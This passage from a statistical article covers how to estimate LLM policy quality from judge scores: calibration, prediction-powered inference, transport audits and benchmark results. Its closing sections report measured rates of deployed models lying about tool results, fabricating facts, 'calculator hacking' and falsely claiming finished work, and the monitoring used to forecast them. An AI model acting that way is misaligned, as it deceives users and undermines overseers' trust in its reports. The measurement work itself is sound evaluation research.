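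Landesberg and Narayan recommend a *two-stage* version, which first fits a smooth curve to predict the label from score and length. It then ranks the replies by this prediction and runs isotonic regression on the ranks instead of the scores. Because isotonic regression comes last, the average still matches the labels even if the smooth curve is poor. On their Arena benchmark, adding length slightly improved the ordering of candidates but not the accuracy of their estimated values.

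A team can add other features, such as the type of query, as long as they vary among the labelled replies.

### Correcting with labels on the candidate's replies

If the reference label is an expert rating, the shop can also have experts rate some of B's replies. The *residual-corrected estimator* uses those ratings to repair the calibrated average:

V̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ f(Sⱼ) + (1/m) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Sᵢ)).

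Here f is the calibration map and Sⱼ is the score of reply j. The left-hand sum covers all n of B's replies. The right-hand sum covers the m replies with a label Y, and adds the average difference between the labels and the calibrated values. If experts rate 100 random replies from B and their ratings average 0.03 below the calibrated values, the estimate for B falls from 0.535 to 0.505, which halves its lead over A.

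The subscript in f₋ᵢ means that the team fits the map without reply i when it calculates that reply's residual. This is necessary whenever the team uses the same labels for both fitting and correction. Isotonic regression's predictions have the same mean as the labels used to fit it, so without this step the residuals would average zero and so would the correction.

The labels in the correction must come from a random sample of B's replies. Residuals on A's replies measure the map's error on A, which is close to zero because the team fitted the map on data from A. They apply to B only if the map is equally accurate, on average, for both policies.

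*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) has the same structure but uses the raw score instead of the calibrated value. In the example, B's raw average is 0.60, and if the labels average 0.095 below the raw scores, the answer is again 0.505. Both versions are right on average however bad the judge is, since the labels measure its error directly, but they differ in precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI in effect assumes the score equals the expected label. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the score by a constant λ, which the team chooses to minimize the variance. With λ = 0 the estimate is just the average label, so a useless judge need not make the estimate worse than the labels alone would.

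If the judge only passes or fails each reply, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as full calibration in large samples, because the judge gives only two scores and a straight line can map them to any two values. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of pass-or-fail judges, both methods typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When scores take more values and their relation to the labels is curved, a flexible map does better than multiplying the scores by a constant.

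### Intervals that include calibration error

Most of the uncertainty in the calibrated average of 0.535 comes from the 100 labels used to fit the map. The calibrated values of B's replies have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so if the map were exact, the mean of 10,000 replies would have a standard error of 0.0014 and a 95% interval of ±0.003. But if labels scatter around their group means with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 25 labels has a standard error of 0.04, and the pooled mean of 50 has one of 0.028. Combining these errors in proportion to B's shares gives a standard error of 0.022, so the interval should be ±0.043, and scoring another 10,000 replies would hardly narrow it.

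A *jackknife* estimates this extra uncertainty without assumptions about the scatter. The team divides the labels into K groups, leaves out one group at a time, refits the map and recalculates the estimate. The variance due to calibration is then

((K − 1)/K) Σₖ (V̂₋ₖ − V̄)²,

where V̂₋ₖ is the estimate without group k and V̄ is the average of these estimates. If five refits give 0.519, 0.527, 0.535, 0.543 and 0.551, the standard error from calibration is 0.023. The team adds the squares of the two standard errors and takes the square root.

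In a *bootstrap*, the team draws prompts from its data at random with replacement, refits the map, and recalculates the residual-corrected estimate. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It must refit the map every time, because reusing the original one would leave out the uncertainty from fitting it.

Landesberg and Narayan checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. Across eight combinations of sample size and labelled share, they contained it 15–52% of the time when computed as if the map were exact, 70–89% with the jackknife and 93–99% with the bootstrap at 2,000 repetitions. The jackknife widens the interval but does not remove the bias from fitting the map to some of the same replies it is then applied to. These results exclude the one candidate they built to break the calibration, so they show how well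 the intervals work when the map holds for the candidate.

### Transport and its audit

Whether the map suits the candidate is the question of *transport*. For any candidate π′, the error of the calibrated average is the average residual on that candidate's replies:

E[Y] − E[f(S,X)] = E[Y − f(S,X)],

where X stands for any extra features, such as length, and all averages are over π′. A calibration fitted on A therefore transports to B if E[Y − f(S,X)] = 0 for B. The map can be wrong for individual replies as long as the errors cancel.

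A calibration learned on A's responses may not transport to B's, even when both answer the same prompts. B may write in a style that the judge overrates, or B may use the same model as the judge. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code in a test by Landesberg and Narayan, the trusted labels averaged 0.065 below the calibrated values.

They recommend auditing each candidate. Experts label 50 to 200 of its replies, and the team tests whether the labels differ on average from the calibrated values. If the test finds no difference, the team reuses the calibration. Otherwise it fits a new one or declines to report a value for that candidate. On their Arena benchmark, the audit flagged a deliberately unhelpful candidate whose labels averaged 0.31 below the calibrated values.

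Errors that large are easy to find, so the shop should worry about smaller ones, such as a bias of 0.03, which would account for half of B's apparent lead. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 residuals has a standard error of 0.02. A conventional 5% test then flags only mean residuals beyond ±0.039. The table shows how often a map with a true bias of 0.03 would pass.

| Labels on B's replies | Standard error | Chance of passing |
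|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 68% |
| 200 | 0.014 | 44% |
| 350 | 0.011 | 20% |

Landesberg and Narayan also used a stricter threshold because they tested four candidates at once. At that threshold, the chance of passing with 100 labels rises to 84%.

So using the labels only for a pass-or-fail test seems wasteful. If the mean residual is −0.03, the audit passes, and the shop reports 0.535 as though the labels had confirmed it. The residual-corrected estimator gives 0.505 from the same 100 labels, with a standard error of about 0.02. When the audit fails, Landesberg and Narayan prefer recalibrating to shifting the estimate in this way, because a shift repairs only the mean. But the team wants to estimate the mean, and the correction is just as appropriate when the audit passes.

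The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. The map might overrate B by 0.1 on billing queries and underrate it by 0.1 on technical ones. If billing queries made up a larger share of next month's traffic, the map would then overrate B on average. The team can test each query type or each tenth of the score range separately, but each test would have fewer labels.

If the reference label is a user outcome, the team can't audit B before release, because no customer has read B's replies. It can check whether earlier calibrations carried over from one released policy to another, or calibrate to the effects that past A/B tests measured, but either way it has to assume that B resembles those earlier changes.

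### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians have long studied the same problem. Researchers may measure blood pressure in a drug trial because waiting for heart attacks would take years. Blood pressure is then a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but harms patients, even though patients with better readings generally do better.

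This can happen to the shop with ordinary numbers. Suppose the judge scores every reply either 0.4 or 0.8, and the outcome is whether the chat solves the customer's problem.

| | Share scoring 0.4 | Settled at 0.4 | Share scoring 0.8 | Settled at 0.8 | Average score | Settled overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.60 | 60% |
| Prompt B | 20% | 35% | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | 51% |

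Under both prompts, higher-scoring replies settle more problems, and B produces more of these replies than A does. Yet B settles fewer problems overall, perhaps because it often quotes wrong delivery dates. Calibrating on A's chats doesn't help, because it would predict that B settles 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66% of problems, six points more than A, when B actually settles nine points fewer.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out conditions that rule this out. The paper studies LLMs that imitate the participants in an experiment rather than LLMs that grade replies, but the same reasoning applies. *Surrogacy*, which goes back to the statistician Ross Prentice, requires that the treatment give no further information about the outcome once we know the surrogate and the user's characteristics. *Comparability* requires that the relation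 between surrogate and outcome be the same where the team learned it and where the team applies it. In the table, prompt B fails on surrogacy, because a reply that scores 0.8 is worth 15 points less when it comes from B.

Transport is a weaker condition because it only requires the errors to average zero for each policy, but it is no easier to verify for a policy that nobody has tried. In data from the news site Upworthy's experiments, raw LLM outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and a flexible calibration recovered the rest. Persson and colleagues had human outcomes for those experiments. They conclude that for a new intervention, no amount of historical data can generally replace human outcomes, and that the assumptions are hardest to defend where the LLM would save the most.

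They also show that random variation in the LLM's output shrinks estimated effects towards zero, and that averaging several outputs per case reduces the problem. A team whose judge gives different scores to the same reply could similarly average several scores per reply. It should use the same number of scores when fitting the map and when applying it, because a map fitted to noisy single scores is too flat for averaged ones.

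### Misclassification correction

When the judge only passes or fails each reply, a team can use its error rates instead of a calibration map. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let q₁ be the share of good replies that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad replies that it fails. If a fraction θ of B's replies are good, the judge passes a fraction

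p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 70% of bad ones. If it passes 66% of B's replies, the estimated share of B's replies that are good is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60.

Misclassification correction is more accurate than calibration when the share of good replies differs between the labelled sample and the candidate. Suppose half of the labelled replies were good, either because half of A's replies are good or because the team picked equal numbers of good and bad ones. In that sample, 75% of the replies the judge passed were good, as were 12.5% of those it failed. The judge passed 66% of B's replies, so a calibration map would estimate B's share of good replies as 0.66 × 0.75 + 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.54. PPI with the same labels would give 0.56. Only misclassification correction gives the true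 value of 0.60, because the judge's error rates do not depend on how many replies are good.

Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this by testing their own method. They changed the share of good examples in the labelled set to 30% or 70% while keeping the test set at about 51%. Their calibrated estimates were off by 0.14 in the direction of the change, but estimates from misclassification correction stayed within about 0.007 of the truth on average.

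The problem can also arise with well-chosen samples. If B is better than A, the share of good replies changes by definition. Transport would then fail for an imperfect judge with constant error rates, and a calibration fitted on A would pull B's estimate towards A's value. In the example above, the estimated gain is 0.04 when the true gain is 0.10. The estimate has the right sign, but an error like this could lead the shop to drop a good candidate as not worth the trouble.

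Misclassification correction gives noisy estimates. The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. In an Arena comparison with a J of about 0.41, Landesberg and Narayan's intervals were a ninth as wide as those from misclassification correction, partly because they used the judge's graded scores. But when Chen and colleagues gave every method the same pass-or-fail verdicts on real Arena votes, the 90% intervals from misclassification correction were still 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for calibration. The formula does not use the share of good replies in the labelled sample, which makes it robust when the sample is unrepresentative but wastes useful information when the sample is random.

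The error rates may not be constant either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for two models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar gap. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, a comparison in this case study favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

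The shop's judge could err in the same way if order numbers make bad replies look convincing. If it passed 40% of B's bad replies, compared with 30% of A's, it would pass 70% of B's replies overall, and the formula with A's error rates would return 0.67 instead of 0.60. A pass rate 0.04 too high causes an error of 0.07 when J is 0.6, and would cause an error of 0.13 if J were 0.3. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, which again requires labels on the candidate's replies.

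The choice depends on what the team expects to stay constant. If the judge's error rates are stable but the share of good replies changes, misclassification correction is more robust, provided J is high. If the team has labels for a random sample of B's own replies, it doesn't need to assume that either stays constant and can use the more precise residual-corrected estimator.

### How many labels a judge can save

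If B needs its own labels anyway, the judge is useful only if it reduces how many are needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on this saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They assume yes-or-no labels on a random sample of one model's outputs, and any number of yes-or-no verdicts from the judge. If ρ is the correlation between verdict and label, no unbiased estimator can make the labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels used with the judge are worth at most 133 labels without it.

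They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

High agreement with experts is poor evidence that a judge is useful. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies are good and the judge agrees with the experts on 80% of them. In the most favourable case, it fails all 200 bad replies and also 200 good ones, so only half of the replies it fails are bad. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' labels is 0.375, which means that 100 expert labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as 160 labels alone. A judge that passes every reply would also agree with the experts 80% of the time, but it would save no labels.

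The theorem's main assumption is that judging is no easier than doing the task. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where a judge has to know the answer. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on the MMLU benchmark, the factor exceeded 2 with yes-or-no verdicts only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With the judge's probabilities instead, it also slightly exceeded 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

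That assumption is less reasonable for the shop, because the judge could read the order record and check the delivery date, which is easier than conducting the conversation. The team might also use the best available model to grade a small, cheap one. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it grades, Dorner and colleagues' limit becomes 2/ε. For example, if 20% of the replies are bad and the judge disagrees with experts on 5% of replies, ε is 1/4, and each expert label could in principle be worth up to eight labels used without the judge.

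Actual savings are often well below the limit. Chen and colleagues used Arena comparisons with only 41 to 49 labels each. A simple binomial calculation gives 90% intervals 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those labels alone, so judges that produced intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide seem to have saved nothing. Misclassification correction needs an even better judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right about 85% of the time before the correction can beat the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

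To save more, the team must reuse labels across candidates, but the theorem assumes fresh labels for each one. Landesberg and Narayan report a 14-fold cost reduction on their Arena benchmark, partly because one set of labels served all five policies. Their baseline is labelling every reply, which would give much more precise estimates, and their figure excludes the cost of the audits.

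## Controlled benchmark tests of the estimators

A team that estimates the value of a new prompt can't tell how far off the estimate is, because it doesn't know the true value. In a benchmark, researchers collect a reference label for every response from every policy. They then hide most of the labels, run each estimator on the rest, and compare its estimate with the average of the full set.

Landesberg and Narayan ran such a test on 5,000 opening messages in English from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every message:

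- "Base", the logging policy, was Llama 3.3 70B with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."
- "Clone" had the same model and prompt but a different random seed.
- "Premium" had the same prompt but the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- "Parallel universe" kept the base model. Its prompt told the model to imagine several replies and give the one that would most improve the user's life.
- "Unhelpful" had a prompt telling the model to confuse and mislead the user.

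GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. Both had the same instructions to score each reply from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. Landesberg and Narayan dropped 39 messages because they couldn't get usable propensities, leaving 4,961. They ran 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five shares of labelled replies, from 5% to 100%, with 50 random repetitions of each combination, for a total of 16,250 runs.

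### Rankings, values and intervals

The table gives averages over all settings for seven of the estimators. A pair of policies counts as correctly ordered if the estimator puts the two in the same order as under GPT-5's full set of labels. Scores are on a 0-to-1 scale. The typical error excludes the unhelpful policy.

| Estimator | Pairs in the right order | Typical error | Typical standard error |
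|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Regeneration, calibrated scores | 91.8% | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Regeneration, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, with length | 94.1% | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Reweighting, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Reweighting, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.160 | 0.182 |

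Calibration cut the typical error by almost three quarters but improved the ranking by only 0.9 points, probably because the judge overrated most policies by a similar amount. An offset that all policies share changes their estimated values but not the differences between them, so their order stays the same. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed 480 labelled base-policy replies that Landesberg and Narayan had made public. The judge's average score was 0.840 and GPT-5's was 0.754, a difference of 0.086, which is close to the typical error of the raw scores. Adding length to the calibration improved the ranking by another 2.6 points, presumably because the judge favours long replies, which helps some policies more than others.

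Because of the offset, none of the raw scores' 95% intervals contained the true value. The estimates were wrong by about 0.08, but with a standard error of 0.004, the intervals extended only 0.008 either side. After calibration, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value, using a bootstrap that refits the calibration map. The documentation of *CJE*, Landesberg and Narayan's software package, gives 93.9% without length and 95.6% with it, from a corrected rerun. High coverage alone doesn't make intervals useful, though. The intervals from raw weights contained the true value 98% of the time because they typically extended 0.36 either side, which covers most of the scale.

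Five policies make ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful policy. An estimator that always ranked that policy last and guessed the rest would order 70% of pairs correctly on average. Base and clone have the same true value, so the "right" order for that pair depends only on which scored higher with GPT-5. Because base and clone are interchangeable, the remaining five pairs contain only three distinct comparisons: the larger model against the smaller one, the new prompt against the old one, and the larger model against the new prompt. If the raw judge scores always ranked the unhelpful policy last, they ordered about 85% of the other six pairs correctly, and length-aware calibration raised this to 91%. That gain is useful, but it comes from very few comparisons.

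### What the logged replies contributed

Both reweighting estimators ranked the policies worse than chance. They can only take weighted averages of the base policy's replies, and these include hardly any attempts to mislead the user, so no set of weights could have shown how bad the unhelpful policy was.

The stabilised weights nevertheless had a typical error of only 0.025, almost as low as calibrated regeneration. These weights are so even that they return roughly the base policy's value for every candidate, so they can't distinguish between candidates. Their error is low because the candidates seem to have values close to the base policy's, apart from the unhelpful policy, which the error figure excludes.

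The clone's effective sample size of 26% showed that the propensities were also faulty. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the harm caused by bad propensities from that caused by poor overlap. Their benchmark therefore tests reweighting as a team could do it with a commercial hosting service in 2025, and the theoretical case against weighting long replies rests on their simulations with exact weights. Any team that wants to reweight text could check its propensities the same way, by scoring a log against an identical copy of the logging policy. Landesberg and Narayan have since kept reweighting only in an old version of their package.

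They had expected doubly robust estimation to perform best because it uses both the new replies and the log. Its best version came within 0.3 points of regeneration, but its standard error was about three times as large. They conclude that the log added noise rather than information.

However, the experiment left little room for the logged data to improve the estimate, because Landesberg and Narayan replaced the recorded outcome with the calibrated judge score in the doubly robust correction. The correction therefore compares two calibrated values of the same score, one from a map fitted to all the labels and one from a map that leaves out part of them. These values are nearly equal, so with moderate weights the estimate can hardly differ from plain regeneration. The hybrid route appeals to the shop because logged replies have real customer outcomes, but this benchmark didn't test how much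 using those outcomes would improve the estimate.

### Candidates that the calibration overrated

The clone, premium and parallel universe policies passed the transport audit. The unhelpful policy failed, with a calibrated estimate that was 0.31 too high. It still ranked last because it was so much worse than the others. Landesberg and Narayan give its corrected value as about 0.48, against about 0.75 for the rest, but 0.48 is more likely the value before correction. If 0.48 were the true value, the calibrated estimate would have been 0.79 and the policy would have ranked first. Subtracting 0.31 from 0.48 gives a true value near 0.17, which also fits the public sample better. Sood found that GPT-5 scored the unhelpful policy 0.645 below base on 20 messages that both policies answered.

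An evaluator could reject this candidate without an audit. In the same 20 comparisons, the judge preferred the base policy's reply in 18 and scored the two replies equally in the other two. It had much more trouble with plausible candidates. In 15 comparisons between base and parallel universe, it tied on nine, and GPT-5 agreed with its choice in four of the other six.

Landesberg and Narayan repeated the experiment on programming tasks, where the reference label is whether the code passes its unit tests. They used 257 problems from the MBPP benchmark and five policies. The base policy, GPT-4o with a standard prompt, passed 87.4% of the time. GPT-4o passed 87.2% with an expert prompt and 87.4% with a terse one. GPT-4o-mini passed 80.9%, and a deliberately buggy policy passed 56.0%. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, predicting the chance that each program would pass.

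The last two policies failed the audit. The calibration overrated GPT-4o-mini by 6.5 percentage points, which Landesberg and Narayan attribute to the model judging its own work. But GPT-4o-mini's pass rate was also 6.5 points below the base policy's 87.4%, so the calibrated estimate must have been 87.4% too, and the judge's scores reflected none of the difference. The calibration overrated the buggy policy by 28 points, estimating its pass rate at 84%, so the scores reflected only about 3 of the 31 points between it and the base policy. Self-preference may have played a part, but the simpler explanation is that this judge could barely tell working code from broken code. Landesberg and Narayan report a Youden's J of only 0.05 for judging code, where 0 means guessing.

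The two policies that passed the audit also fit this explanation, since their pass rates were almost the same as the base policy's. Calibration with 97 labels reduced their typical error from 0.048 to 0.033. By a simple binomial calculation, the average of 97 labels on the base policy has a standard error of 0.034, so it would have predicted their pass rates just as well. With 244 labels, the calibrated error was 0.019, and the same calculation gives 0.021 for the labels alone. The replication confirms that labels can correct a biased judge, but it offers little evidence that the judge helps predict how a new policy will perform.

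### The cost claim

Landesberg and Narayan's saving is 14-fold for five policies and 8.8-fold for a single policy. For five policies, having GPT-5 label all 25,000 replies, 5,000 from each policy, would cost $55. Their method costs $4.05, of which $3.50 is for the judge to score every reply and $0.55 is for labelling 5% of the base policy's replies. In this setting, the calibrated estimates put 99% of pairs in the right order. The 50 repetitions behind that figure are not independent, because they used nearly the same replies and judge scores and differed mainly in which replies had labels.

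Auditing the four candidates with 100 labels each would add $0.88 and reduce the saving to about 11-fold. If the labels came from paid experts, the judge's cost would hardly matter, and the audits would raise the number of labels from 250 to 650.

For the same $4.05, a team could buy about 1,840 GPT-5 labels, or 368 for each policy. Sood found that these labels had a standard deviation of 0.227, so each policy's average would have a standard error of about 0.012, without a judge or a transport assumption. Sood also found a correlation of only 0.39 between the judge's scores and GPT-5's, partly because the judge gave 61% of replies a score of exactly 0.85. Under the limit that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved for yes-or-no labels, a correlation that low means that 100 labels on one policy, combined with the judge's scores, would be at most as precise as 118 labels alone. If something similar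 holds for graded scores, most of the saving must come from reusing one calibration for all five policies, which depends on the transport assumption.

A 5% share of labels was not the best use of the money either. If scoring a reply costs c_S and labelling one costs c_Y, Landesberg and Narayan show that the most precise estimate for a given budget has

labels / scored replies = √(c_S/c_Y) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval),

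where σ²_cal and σ²_eval measure how much variance comes from fitting the map and from sampling the prompts. On the Arena data, the cost ratio was 0.064 and the variance ratio 0.45, which gives 17%. Evaluating five policies with one calibration multiplies the scoring cost by five and raises the share to 38%.

### Headline experiments with human clicks

Unlike the Arena benchmark, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren's test on the Upworthy archive uses human behaviour in randomised experiments as its reference. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how many people clicked on each. Persson and colleagues discarded tests with a known randomisation bug and headlines with fewer than 100 views, then kept the two most-viewed headlines from each test. To study the effect of phrasing a headline as a question, they used the 417 remaining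 tests in which only one headline was a question.

They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each headline's click rate among typical Upworthy readers of the time, and averaged ten answers per headline. They then fitted maps from these predictions to real click rates, using the headline's length, the week and the number of headlines in the test as extra features. Each map predicted click rates only for tests that were not used to fit it.

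| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors' clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw LLM predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The last two rows come from flexible methods that combine many decision trees. Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration closes the gap, meaning that the remaining difference is within sampling error. But the best estimate recovers only about two thirds of the effect. The data are compatible with full recovery but don't demonstrate it, because the 95% interval for the random forest's remaining gap runs from slightly below zero to about 0.10 points, which is most of the effect.

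For a linear map, random variation between the LLM's answers shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

R = V / (V + σ²/K),

where V is the variance of the LLM's average answer between headlines, after allowing for the extra features, σ² is the variance between repeated answers to the same headline, and K is the number of answers averaged. If the two variances are equal, one answer per headline recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%. On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few answers. It was not steady, however. The boosted trees gave an effect of about −0.10 points with five answers per headline and −0.072 with ten, so some of the differences between methods are probably noise.

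Persson and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why the raw predictions fell short. This seems doubtful, because averaging predictions over many headlines cancels random errors, and the expected raw effect is the same with one answer as with ten. More likely, GPT-4o-mini's predictions understated how much questions put readers off, an error that calibration can correct but averaging more answers can't.

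In a further check, the maps were fitted on the earliest 80% of the tests and applied to the rest. The linear map's predicted click rates were off by 0.20 points on average, which is more than the effect of a question in the headline. The flexible maps were off by 0.07 to 0.08 points, within sampling error. The estimated effect, however, was off by at most 0.013 points with any of the maps, because click rates had shifted alike for both kinds of headline and the shift cancelled in the comparison, much as the judge's offset did on the Arena data.

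Persson and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o-mini had memorised the archive. When given the first four words of each of 300 headlines, the model never came close to reproducing the rest. But the calibration had a different advantage, because it learned from other tests that included question headlines. The shop would have this advantage only if it had already run many A/B tests of the same kind of change.

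### Human grades and live users

GPT-5's labels are a weak substitute for human judgement in the Arena benchmark. The judge comes from the same company as GPT-5 and had the same instructions, so both models may favour answers that users would not. If both score confident answers too highly, for example, calibrating the judge to GPT-5 will preserve the error, and an audit with GPT-5's labels will not detect it. The package's documentation now describes the benchmark as a "model-reference study, not human validation".

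The documentation also describes a check against physicians' grades on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. It covers 29,511 records, each pairing a response with one grading criterion. GPT-4o-mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. Landesberg and Narayan report that the two judges differed by up to 73 points on some categories of criteria. After calibration with 5% of the physicians' labels, the estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the full result. But the average of that many random yes-or-no labels has a standard error of at most 1.3 points, so averaging the labels could have come as close without either judge. The check was also a single replay on existing data, with no change of policy between the labelled records and the rest.

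People wrote the Arena messages, but the benchmark did not record how anyone reacted to the five policies' replies. Each conversation ended after one reply, so a policy that answered well but led to a confused second turn would not have scored lower. Upworthy's visitors did react, but to headlines on a news site. Neither test can show whether a better calibrated score means more of the shop's customers will solve their problem or come back. The *CJE* documentation accordingly recommends using its method "ahead of, not instead of, an A/B test".

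## Release forecasts from regenerated responses

The Arena and Upworthy tests had reference labels, but neither measured a new policy after it was deployed. OpenAI has done this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The company forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, releases the model, and then measures the same behaviours in live traffic. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described an earlier version on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. The version OpenAI announced in June 2026 uses a slightly refined form of their list of misaligned behaviours.

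### From a logged conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe a procedure that comes down to six steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message. The resulting prefix may include several earlier exchanges.
2. Have the candidate write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
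4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones and freeze a grader for each, in this case an LLM judge with a fixed prompt.
5. Take the share of responses that each grader flags as the forecast of the live rate.
6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's live responses and compare the rates.

If the shop replayed 10,000 prefixes with prompt B and a grader flagged 40 replies for promising a delivery date without a lookup, the forecast would be 0.4%.

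Because the sampling is by message, a chat with 20 customer messages is 20 times as likely to supply a given prefix as a chat with one. The forecast is therefore a failure rate per reply. If failures were independent, a rate of 0.4% per reply would affect about 4% of ten-reply chats.

The graders have to stay frozen because a change in the grader could look like a change in the model, but freezing them doesn't make them accurate. Suppose the true rate of some behaviour is 10 per 100,000 replies, and the grader also wrongly flags 20 per 100,000. The forecast and the live measurement would both be about 30 per 100,000, so the forecast would look accurate despite being about three times the true rate. The comparison in step 6 tests only whether replay predicts the graders' labels. Checking whether those labels are correct requires a separate calibration against trusted labels.

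The method regenerates only one response per prefix. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### The GPT-5 releases

The study uses about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of the "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series.

| Model | Period sampled | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
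| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

Each forecast uses prefixes from the previous model's traffic, so there are forecasts for the last three models. The researchers left out enterprise traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, chats by OpenAI's employees, traffic from other companies' software, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

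They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing tool results, and the model's remarks about being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response, and for the nine misalignment categories it also read the model's hidden reasoning. None of the categories measures whether a response helped the user. The shop could use such a forecast to estimate how often B would invent a delivery date, but not how many more customers B would satisfy.

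The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts and statistical tests, filing them publicly before looking at the outcomes. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, around the time of release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live outcomes. OpenAI did not have these new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

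### How close the forecasts came

Across the releases, OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the live rate was 10 per 100,000 responses, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
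| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because the rate tripled and the replay predicted it almost exactly. But many rates changed little between models, and a forecast of "no change" does well on those. Calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories, the median error is about 1.5 both for the GPT-5.4 forecasts and for a "no change" forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

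Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. The correlation mostly reflects stable differences between categories. For example, both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished work at least 50 times as often as they gave unsafe help with self-harm. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with live rates works out at about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

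### Which way the rates moved

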